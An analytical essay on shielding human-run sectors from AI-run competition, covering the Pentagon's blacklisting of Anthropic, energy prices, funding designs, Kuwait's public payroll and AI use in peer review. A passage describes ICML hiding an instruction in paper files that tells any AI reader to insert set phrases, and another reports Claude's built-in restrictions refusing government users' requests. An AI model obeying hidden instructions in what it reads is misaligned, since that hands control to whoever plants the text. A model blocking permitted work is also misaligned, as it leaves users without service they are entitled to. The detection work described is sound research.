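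The government argued that elected leaders, rather than a technology company, should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, in a post quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, warned that it could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He said Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its rules. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

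Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers. The evidence favoured Anthropic on Michael's central fear. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and could not see what users asked. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Before the designation, it had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

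On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in that case that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It had also kept negotiating after the designation, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while this one covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing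 what government users asked. One case was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The California court noted that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem and found no sign of malice.

For other buyers, the most important part of the D.C. Circuit ruling is the majority's response to the point that Anthropic has no off switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". A customer can control an old copy completely, but must return to the supplier for updates. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also worried that models with too many restrictions could shut down unexpectedly and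 cause operations to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, which an openly stated contract term is not, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It fears that the government could use a law against foreign espionage to coerce its own suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full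 court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals court described a real form of dependence, but excluding Anthropic did not end it. If Claude is no riskier than other closed models, a new supplier will also shape its product through training. After removing a supplier that disagreed with it, the Pentagon will depend on one that, for now, does not.

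Federal agencies differed in how quickly they stopped using Claude after Trump ordered them to. The government's personnel office blocked access the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. Three days after the order, the health department was still telling staff to find out where they depended on Claude. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove it, presumably because some uses were hard to replace quickly. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes Anthropic's objection that the Pentagon called the company a danger while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

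Few organisations could follow the Pentagon's example. Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the government could also threaten penalties. A nursing cooperative that disliked its supplier's terms could only look for another supplier. It is also unclear which side's success would have left people with more influence. The government was defending the right of elected leaders to run the military, while Anthropic's terms would have prevented the use of AI for killing without human control and for mass surveillance of citizens.

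### Bidding for land and energy

Human-run organisations also have to compete with AI-run firms for the same inputs. The theatre in the earlier example could lose its site because the AI-run company's income had grown much faster. An AI-run company may also earn far more from each unit of electricity than a human-run one can.

Suppose an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Each kilowatt-hour then brings in about $1.43. Once the owner has paid for the chip, running it makes sense at almost any electricity price below that, roughly ten times what American businesses usually pay. If the owner is still deciding whether to buy, and the chip and building cost $1.50 an hour, the most it can pay is

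($2 − $1.50) / 1.4 = about 36 cents per kilowatt-hour

That is still nearly three times the usual business price. A bakery or public swimming pool would probably close long before paying it.

Data centres already affect electricity demand and prices in some places. In Ireland they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 American states and Washington, D.C., the auction price paid to power plants for being available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion bill to existing and expected data centres. Closures of older plants and changes in the auction's rules also raised the price.

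People can lose access to electricity without being outbid when connections depend more on the order of the queue than on price. In 2022 London's government warned that some new housing in the west of the city might wait until 2035 for an electricity connection, partly because data centres had already reserved much of the capacity. Engineers later found ways to connect some homes sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues expect goods that need a lot of land or energy to become scarce and expensive first, while entertainment and other things AI can produce cheaply stay plentiful. If AI systems use a resource more productively than people do, markets will keep moving it to them, even if their owners don't wish to harm anyone. This theory is about a much more automated economy, and today's electricity bills are weak evidence for it. High prices also encourage firms to build power plants, so the danger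 is greater where supply is slow to expand, as with grid connections.

### What the remedies remove and leave

The most familiar remedy is to use several suppliers. This makes it harder for one supplier to exploit the hospital's dependence, since the hospital can credibly threaten to leave, and it protects against the failure of a single firm. It does much less against failures that the suppliers share. If three suppliers each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud provider they all use, all three fail together about one time in a thousand. Using several suppliers also doesn't help if one government can impose the same terms on all of them.

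A government can instead own the computers. A cloud company then can't cut off a ministry or raise its prices, and officials can give hospitals priority in a shortage. But the government still depends on whoever makes the chips, develops the models and supplies the power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol belongs to the public sector, but all of its 5,448 main AI chips come from Nvidia. Britain will also need a supplier for replacement chips, and taxpayers will have to pay for them.

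Open-weight models address a different dependence, on the developer of the model. The developer publishes the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves, so a hospital can run its own copy on any suitable computer, and the developer can't withdraw or change that copy. But the copy keeps the behaviors it learned in training, including any that nobody has noticed. It also becomes outdated, which is the problem the appeals court described. Skilled staff can adapt an open-weight model through further training, but making a much better one takes far more compute than a hospital has. If developers stop publishing new models, users will fall behind.

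Stocks of fuel, drugs and spare parts, or a saved copy of a model, let an organisation continue through an interruption or refuse a bad offer for a while, but they leave its long-term dependence in place. A 30-day reserve of drugs is enough if another distributor can deliver in 20 days, but not if setting up a new one takes six months. Services such as laboratory testing can't be stored, so hospitals need another laboratory or the ability to run the tests themselves.

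Reserving land and power protects human-run organisations from having to outbid AI-run ones. A hospital with a legal right to five megawatts at a regulated price is safer than one with a fixed sum of money, because the sum buys less as prices rise. Rules about new demand can also help, such as the 2025 proposal by Ireland's energy regulator to require new data centres to bring enough generation or storage to match what they take from the grid. Even with these protections, the hospital depends on the firms that run the grid and make its equipment, and on legislators to keep the reservation in force. If the hospital can sell its right, it may accept a generous offer. If it can't, the gap between what the electricity earns in the hospital and what it could earn in a data centre may grow every year, giving AI-run firms more to gain from changing the law.

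## Who pays for the protected sector, and what that does to its political weight

A hospital that has secured its electricity and drugs still has to cover the gap between what its human staff cost and what an AI-run clinic would charge. Taxpayers can cover it through a subsidy, or patients through higher prices if the law bans the cheaper clinics. As the economy grows, this burden can become trivial or stay just as heavy, depending mostly on how the staff's pay changes.

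### The cost of the shield

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and 20 of that goes to human-run services that AI-run firms could supply for 4. Keeping people in the work then costs an extra 16, or 16% of output. If customers pay 4 and the state pays the rest, the state needs a 20% tax on the other 80 of output.

Now suppose the economy grows to 500 while the sector keeps the same staff and provides the same services.

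| | Cost with human staff | Cost if AI-run | Extra cost | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of 100 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 16% |
| Economy of 500, pay unchanged | 20 | 4 | 16 | 3.2% |
| Economy of 500, pay doubles | 40 | 4 | 36 | 7.2% |
| Economy of 500, pay grows fivefold | 100 | 4 | 96 | 19.2% |

Further progress in AI hardly changes these figures. Even if the AI-run service became free, the extra cost would rise by only 4. Few taxpayers would notice the subsidy if pay stays flat, but if pay keeps up with the economy, the tax needed on everything else rises from 20% to 24%.

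Pay in the protected sector could plausibly stay flat. Hospitals raise nurses' pay partly because nurses could work elsewhere, and in this economy most other jobs are gone. Nurses might still do better if rich customers competed for human care, or if nurses had enough other income to quit. Otherwise the sector becomes cheap because its staff have nowhere else to go, which also leaves them poorly placed to make demands.

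Costing only 3% of national output helps protect the sector. Governments keep opera houses and royal families that they would soon abolish if these took a sixth of national output. But the people who pay for such a cheap sector would also lose little if it stopped operating. Suppose everyone pays 30% of their income in tax. At the start, the sector's staff pay 6 of the state's 30 in tax revenue. In the economy of 500 with unchanged pay, they pay 6 of 150, and most of their wages come from the state. If they refused to pay tax, the treasury could stop the subsidy.

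### Taxation and representation

Rulers have often had to give taxpayers a say in return for their money. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he needed funds to fight the Scots. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that depending on taxpayers made states more responsive. They add that even tax collection depends on most people complying without force.

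A state can't fund a large protected sector from wages once wages are a small part of income. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a state can raise by taxing labour:

largest labour tax revenue as a share of output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, taxes on labour can raise at most 46% of output when labour receives 60% of all income, and under 10% when labour receives 10%. With labour's share that low, the money for human-run hospitals and schools would have to come mainly from the AI-run economy.

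Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people lose their wages and the state makes up the difference, the burden of keeping people well off moves from the economy to the state. An unemployed nurse would have no wage to fall back on if the government cut her benefits. With a subsidised job she could at least strike, though this would give her leverage only if the state couldn't quickly hand her work to AI.

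### What oil shows

The closest evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. His results suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduced the demand for a say in government, and that oil money also paid for police and soldiers. In later work, he found that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received, while high taxes alone made no clear difference. If the same pattern held, a protected sector that people enjoy and AI firms pay for would weaken the pressure for representation.

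Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They objected that oil-rich dictatorships may have differed from other countries before anyone found oil there. They therefore followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen re-examined the same data and found a harmful effect on democracy from about the late 1970s. By then, many governments had nationalised their oil industries and were keeping profits that foreign companies used to take.

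If Ross and Andersen are right, the effect depends on who collects the money as well as how much there is. A government that owned its country's AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. One that taxed a handful of private AI firms would differ, because it would have to keep those firms content.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It had a constitution from 1814 and universal suffrage from 1913, long before it found its first large oil field in 1969. Its oil fund, worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, now covers roughly a quarter of government spending, and the country is still among the most democratic in the world. Most states that might shield human work are also established democracies, so in one way Norway is a better guide to them than the Gulf states are. But Norwegians still pay high taxes, including a 25% sales tax on most goods, and the state still needs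 their labour. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large oil income, but not whether one can survive when the state no longer needs its workers.

### Kuwait

Most citizens of Gulf oil states live comfortably, which makes the Gulf a more useful comparison than Irwin and colleagues suggest. They incorrectly claim that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In Kuwait, the government payroll resembles a large shielded sector. At the end of June 2026, 397,165 Kuwaitis, or 80.1% of working citizens, had public-sector jobs, according to official figures in GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). Foreigners, who can't vote, did most of the work, filling 96.4% of private-sector jobs and making up about 85% of the whole workforce.

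According to the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), public employees in Kuwait work shorter hours, have more job security and earn 40–60% more than people in comparable private jobs. Their wages and allowances cost over 31% of GDP, the highest share in the Gulf. Oil and the returns on invested oil money supply about 91% of government revenue. The IMF warns that the wage bill could reach 45% of GDP by 2050 if hiring continues at its current pace. Kuwait therefore resembles the bottom row of the table more than the row with unchanged pay.

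Kuwait also had a parliament that DW's *Kuwait* described in 2024 as the only democratically elected one among the Gulf Arab states that put some check on its rulers. Kuwait's history partly supports the link between taxes and representation. Before oil, the ruler relied on merchants for revenue, and in 1938 they made him accept an elected council, which lasted about six months. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that the merchants later gave up their claim to power in exchange for a share of the oil money. Yet the modern parliament first met in 1963, when the state already relied on oil revenue. Michael Herb, in *The Wages of Oil* (2014), attributes it largely to Iraq's claim on Kuwait in 1961, which gave the ruling family a reason other than taxes to seek its citizens' loyalty.

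On 10 May 2024, a month after an election, Emir Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah dissolved Kuwait's parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, saying he would not allow "the misuse of democracy to destroy the state". This gave him and his government legislative power for up to four years, according to International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024).

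Growth in government employment did not prevent Kuwaitis from losing their parliament. The number of Kuwaitis in government jobs rose 46%, from 263,865 at the end of 2014 to 383,993 in early 2024, according to official data in *Kuwait*, published by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf labour markets. Losing the parliament hardly affected the payroll, which was less than 2% smaller a year later. Most working citizens kept a job and an income but lost their elected check on the government.

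Those who object publicly now take a serious risk. On 5 September 2026, Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced at least five former members of parliament to prison, mostly for statements it considered false news or challenges to the emir's powers. Three days later, another court upheld an eight-year sentence against another former member. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that some of the defendants had only criticised compulsory fingerprint and face scans. The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) reports that in August the government also backed wider grounds for revoking citizenship. Since most government jobs go to citizens, making citizenship easier to revoke also makes it easier to take away people's livelihoods.

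Public jobs may not have caused any of this. The emir could already dissolve parliament at will, and his predecessors had suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. Many Kuwaitis were also tired of years of deadlock between parliament and government, so some may have accepted the dissolution willingly. A smaller public payroll doesn't guarantee citizens more power, either. By June 2026 private firms in Oman employed 48,775 more Omanis than the government did, according to People Matters' *Oman's private sector drives Omani employment growth as jobs rise 8.6%*, but Oman's sultan still faces no parliament as strong as Kuwait's was. Kuwait's experience is evidence against the claim that employing most citizens protects their influence, but only weak evidence that such employment destroys it.

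Herb's comparison of Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates suggests that citizens' political influence protected their public jobs. Kuwait's parliament defended public employment and benefits for citizens, while rulers in the Emirates were freer to build an economy around business and foreign labour. If he is right, Kuwait's public payroll is less secure now than its size suggests, because cuts would no longer need the approval of an elected body. The IMF wants Kuwait to limit hiring to the number of people who retire and to keep wage growth below inflation. In January 2026 officials approved changes that tie allowances to performance.

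The payroll also depends on one source of income. In April 2026 the World Bank's *Kuwait* reported that conflict in the region had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and halted the country's oil exports. It forecast that the economy would shrink by 6.4% that year. Kuwait has an unusually large sovereign fund, worth an estimated 640% of GDP, which is enough to pay the wage bill for about twenty years. Few other countries could keep paying a third of GDP in wages after losing their main export.

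### Funding that is hard to revoke

Governments can make a protected sector's funding easier or harder to take away. The main designs differ in who can end it and what happens to it if nobody acts.

| Funding | Who can end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | A majority of legislators, at the next budget | The money usually stops |
| Earmarked tax on AI or compute | A majority of legislators, by repealing the tax | The money continues, but the amount varies |
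| Endowment | A government willing to take the assets | The money continues while investments pay |
| Citizen-owned capital | A government that taxes or seizes it, or the owners by selling | People keep an income, but the sector gets nothing automatically |
| Constitutional guarantee | A supermajority, or a ruler whom nobody stops | The guarantee continues if courts enforce it |

A budget set each year gives opponents repeated chances to cut it, but it also lets voters see what they pay and correct bad spending. A sector with guaranteed funding has less reason to serve anyone outside it.

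Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of an AI model that is collected at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The cloud provider that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax. It would first use checks that don't require access to the model's internal workings, then charge a standard rate based on average use if those checks failed, and inspect the model itself only as a last resort. The country where people use the AI would receive the money, so a country without AI companies could still fund human-run services. Irwin and colleagues judge that a tax on computing operations would be just as easy to audit but more likely to hold back innovation.

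The proposal has gaps that matter for a shielded sector. It exempts sales between businesses, so an AI-run clinic might buy its diagnoses untaxed and keep its full price advantage over a human-run hospital. It also has no solution yet for firms that run models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues accept that countries with powerful AI industries might block it.

A modest rate would not pay for a large sector either. To raise the extra 16 in the first example, a 10% tax would need taxable AI sales of 160, more than the whole economy produces. Once the economy reaches 500, sales of 160 are plausible, and the tax could fund the sector if wages there had stayed flat. If those wages had kept up with the economy, the tax would need sales of 960, almost twice total output. Earmarking doesn't guarantee extra money, because legislators can cut the sector's ordinary budget by whatever the new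 tax brings in.

An endowment would avoid yearly funding decisions, but it would have to be very large. At a 4% return, raising 16 a year takes a fund of 400, which is four times the annual output of the economy in the first example. Norway's fund is about that size relative to its economy, after three decades of saving oil money. Higher returns in a fast-growing AI economy would reduce the size needed, and a government could start with a small fund. Governments have confiscated protected wealth before, so the fund's legal status would matter as much as its size.

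Alaska's oil fund illustrates this difference between saved money and promised payments. A 1976 amendment to the state's constitution protects the fund's principal, while an ordinary law sets the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the dividend needed a yearly appropriation like any other spending, which meant residents couldn't rely on the payment even though the fund survived.

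Imas raised the same worry in his interview with Patel, warning that for people who rely on a government cheque, "it really matters who's in power". Like Davidson, he preferred giving people capital of their own, such as shares. But it is hard to choose which shares, since today's leading AI company may fail and an unknown robotics firm may take its place. Trammell answered that governments can raise money in one way and distribute it in another, for example by levying a broad tax on consumption and using the revenue to buy shares for everyone.

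Owners can also lose their capital without any government taking it. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also make the shares feel less like property and leave them more vulnerable to later changes in the law. Even if the scheme worked, the dividends would go to people, and would support the human-run sector only if they chose to spend them there.

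A constitutional guarantee holds only if people are prepared to enforce it. In 2024, Kuwait's emir suspended parts of the constitution, including the article that forbade him to do so (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Alaska's guarantee has held for half a century, but Alaska has independent courts and regular elections. Guarantees are therefore least reliable where people have already lost the influence that the protected sector is supposed to restore.

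### What public money should support

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, doubt that governments should pay for work at all when a basic income would do. They argue that once machines can produce plenty, the people who should stop working first are those who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. Anyone who values the routine or purpose of work could continue without a subsidy. They see two reasons for public support: the work benefits other people, or workers underestimate how much it benefits them. In words, their formula for the right subsidy is

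subsidy = (benefit to others + benefit the worker overlooks) / value to the worker of one more dollar

An extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, so the same benefit to others justifies a larger subsidy in a richer economy.

Korinek and Juelfs mention social connections and political stability among the benefits of work to others. Human influence could be another. If a judge refuses to sign an unlawful order, everyone is safer, and she can't charge them for it. Korinek and Juelfs would also ask whether a cheaper method could provide the same benefit, and they expect one usually could in the long run. They accept support for jobs during the transition, while people adjust to life without work.

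If the aim is to preserve human influence, this argument favours paying for selected posts over paying for a whole sector. Suppose the judges, auditors and inspectors whose refusal matters cost 1% of output. The state could raise their pay in line with the economy indefinitely, and they would still cost 1%. It could then afford to keep them well paid and hard to bribe, which it might not be able to do for a sector that made up a fifth of the economy.

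Korinek and Juelfs also propose a basic income that grows automatically with the part of national income that doesn't come from labour. A protected sector's budget could follow the same rule. This would stop its staff from falling behind as the AI-run economy grows, but keep the sector as expensive as in the bottom row of the table, so the AI-run firms that pay the taxes would have much more to gain from ending it.

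Recent American elections give only indirect evidence of what voters would pay for a protected sector. In November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses from AI. But opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, and the measures restricted construction. Voters weren't deciding whether to pay higher taxes or prices so that a person could keep a job. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests. Americans have been willing to block AI projects that burden their own towns,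 but that is different from paying for a human-run sector every year.

The pace of job losses may affect willingness to pay for the protected sector. Imas told Patel that even a two-point rise in unemployment can transform politics, and that the American government spent quickly during the pandemic because the emergency was obvious. He worries more about gradual losses, in which people find new jobs that pay less. Automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators between about 1920 and 1940, and many of the women who had done the work ended up in worse-paid jobs.

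## How competition from AI-run rivals weakens a protected sector

AI-run rivals can weaken a human-run sector even if its funding is secure. Customers and good staff may leave. The staff who stay may quietly hand their work to AI. AI-run firms may lobby for exemptions from the law that keeps them out, and countries without such a law may get ahead.

### When customers and good staff leave

When a human-run organisation loses customers, it becomes more expensive for those who remain. Suppose a school has fixed costs of $6 million a year and spends another $4,000 on each of its 1,000 pupils, for a total of $10,000 per pupil. If 300 leave for AI tuition, the cost per pupil rises to about $12,600, which gives more parents a reason to leave.

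The effect of competition also depends on which customers leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman concluded that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. Public money covered the railways' losses, so losing these customers didn't force anyone to improve the service. A subsidised hospital could have the same problem if its most demanding patients moved to AI-run clinics.

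AI-run firms need few people, but they can pay a great deal for the best ones. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Young people may also avoid a profession before AI can do its work well. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Neither workers nor employers want to invest in skills that they expect machines to replace, so the supply of skilled people shrinks and automation becomes more necessary.

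An early sign that a protected sector is weakening is fewer good applicants for each post, since staff numbers can hold steady until a generation retires. Losing staff is mainly a danger during the transition, because nurses and teachers have few places to go once most other jobs have gone. But patients and parents can keep leaving for AI-run services for as long as AI improves. Loyalty slows them, and so does a law that leaves them no alternative. For example, a defendant can't take her case to an AI-run court if none exists.

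### When staff hand their work to AI

An organisation can become human-run in name only without anyone deciding that it should. A tired official asks an AI system for a summary, then for a draft, and eventually signs drafts she has barely read.

The best measurements come from peer review in machine learning, where conferences ask human experts to judge each paper. In November 2025 the detection company Pangram checked about 70,000 reviews published by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that AI had written 21% of the reviews entirely and had helped with more than half, though ICLR allows reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar. Reviews with more AI in them gave higher scores, which Emi takes as a sign that reviewers had let AI judge the papers as well as write about them. Careless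 reviewers may also be both more generous and more likely to use AI, which could explain the same pattern.

Pangram sells its detector, so independent tests matter. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews of known origin. Pangram's caught 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the human ones, though it may have seen those human reviews in training. It also labelled as AI-written 3.1% of the human reviews that AI had only polished. If AI had polished all the other ICLR reviews in this way, these error rates would lower the estimate from 21% to about 19%. The true figure could be lower still, because detectors also tend to label as AI-written the reviews that a person outlined and AI expanded.

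Another detector, *Sem-Detect* (2026), classified 5% of the reviews for a sample of about 600 ICLR papers as AI-generated, while Pangram's software classified 24%. But *Sem-Detect* also classified 61% as human reviews refined by AI, so both methods detected AI involvement in most reviews. The methods differ in where they draw the line between AI editing and AI writing, and nobody knows the true share of AI-generated reviews for these papers.

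A second conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried a ban. In 2026 it prohibited some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their text. Nobody who had insisted on using AI came under the ban. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file that told any AI reading it to put two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who obeyed the ban would almost never use both. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that 506 reviewers under the ban had submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases. The conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The chance of wrongly flagging even one review was about 1 in 10,000, but the method mostly caught people who gave the file to an AI system and pasted in the answer.

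Far more people had broken the rule. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference, excluding those the organisers had caught. Among respondents under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. The most common reasons for improper use were heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. The survey was voluntary, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Pangram's software classified only about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written.

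When the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to either a ban on AI assistance or a looser policy, 48% of reviews under the ban appeared human-written, compared with 35% under the looser policy. But scores and acceptance rates were almost the same under both policies, so AI assistance may do little harm to decisions about papers, at least when many reviewers in both groups use it.

Reviews are also becoming more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an AI system to list the criticisms in each ICLR review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The measured overlap between two reviews rose from 12.0% to 21.3% in a year, and a third review now adds 5.46 new criticisms on average, down from 6.12. Overlap rose most where a detector flagged both reviews as AI-written, but it also rose among reviews the detector didn't flag. The detector also flagged about 40% of human reviews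 that AI had polished, so it can't separate polishing from delegation, and Gusev doesn't claim that AI caused the whole change. If AI use is behind much of it, a conference that collects three signed reviews is getting fewer than three independent opinions.

### Officials and courts

The evidence about government is thinner, and much of it consists of mistakes that someone happened to notice. In July 2025 the US federal judge Julien Neals withdrew a decision after lawyers pointed out that it contained invented quotations. Another federal judge, Henry Wingate, replaced an order that contained similar errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, both judges said their staff had used AI. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers.

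Lawyers and litigants have also submitted filings that contain material invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings, and it had more than 500 entries by November 2025. This evidence is fairly reliable because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. But the database leaves out AI-drafted filings with accurate citations, and the count may rise partly because judges are checking more. Many entries involve people without a lawyer, so their use of AI didn't replace a lawyer's judgement.

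Other officials have also left traces of AI use. In May 2025 reporters found that a White House report on children's health cited studies that didn't exist. Some of its links contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to references, which is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT but doesn't show how much of the report came from it or whether a superior had approved. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and more than half admitted hiding their AI use. The study covered employees in general, so the rates among officials could be quite different.

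Managers can look for warning signs before such errors appear. Staff may finish work much faster without changing their methods, reject fewer drafts, or write in increasingly similar ways. Lighter workloads would remove one of the main reasons for cheating. Some of the ICML reviewers also proposed giving everyone an approved AI system that records how they use it. Penalties help too. For example, ICLR rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it.

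### Why a larger cost gap invites evasion

A person who thinks only about money will break a rule against AI if

saving > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose an expert's report costs $100 to produce by hand and $60 with AI. The ICML trap flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while Pangram's software classified roughly half as not fully human, so a rule-breaker's review had about a 3% chance of being flagged. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed $1,300 to deter someone from saving $40, or $3,200 if AI brings the cost of the report down to $2.

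The saving in this example can't exceed $100 unless experts' pay rises, but better AI can still make breaking the ban more tempting by doing better work. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Other comparisons they cite have mixed results. In one, human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But if King and Worthington are right, a reviewer who obeys the ban spends more time and gives worse advice, so even a conscientious reviewer has a reason to break it.

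Kulveit and colleagues call restrictions on AI stopgaps for two reasons. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by getting round it, and progress in AI raises that value even if the rule never changes. Restrictions also work much less well unless most countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues still think stopgaps could be important steps towards sturdier solutions. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that many people would agree to act as fronts for AI systems, and he expects human overseers who argue or slow things down to lose their jobs.

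### When rivals lobby for exemptions

An AI-run firm that can't enter a market gains more from changing the law than from cheating, since it can then sell openly. It rarely needs to remove all of the protection, because a legislature can keep the requirement for a human doctor but redefine supervision so that one doctor covers ten thousand patients, or replace approval of every decision with occasional audits. Utah announced looser oversight for some AI prescribing within a year of its first pilot. Revenue from each exemption can also fund lobbying for the next.

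Money can create an exemption quickly. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times what their opponents spent, on a California ballot measure that excused them from treating their drivers as employees. About 59% of voters approved it. Voters may have wanted cheap rides whatever the campaign had cost, so the result doesn't prove that the companies bought it. Kulveit and colleagues give the older example of tobacco companies, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes.

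If legislators come to depend on AI-run firms for taxes or campaign money, people who have already lost their economic influence may have little power left to defend the law protecting the sector.

Professions lobby too, which slows this process. American doctors' associations have opposed independent practice by nurse practitioners for decades, but more than half of the states now let these nurses treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Many patients benefited, particularly where doctors were scarce, so an exemption doesn't by itself show that rivals have captured the legislature. An exemption is more worrying when the firms that will use it drafted the wording, especially if the law has no expiry date and nobody has to report the results.

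### When other countries drop their shields

A country can resist all domestic lobbying against its protected sectors and still fall behind a country that has no such protections. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least power. Governments may then remove protections that most of their citizens support.

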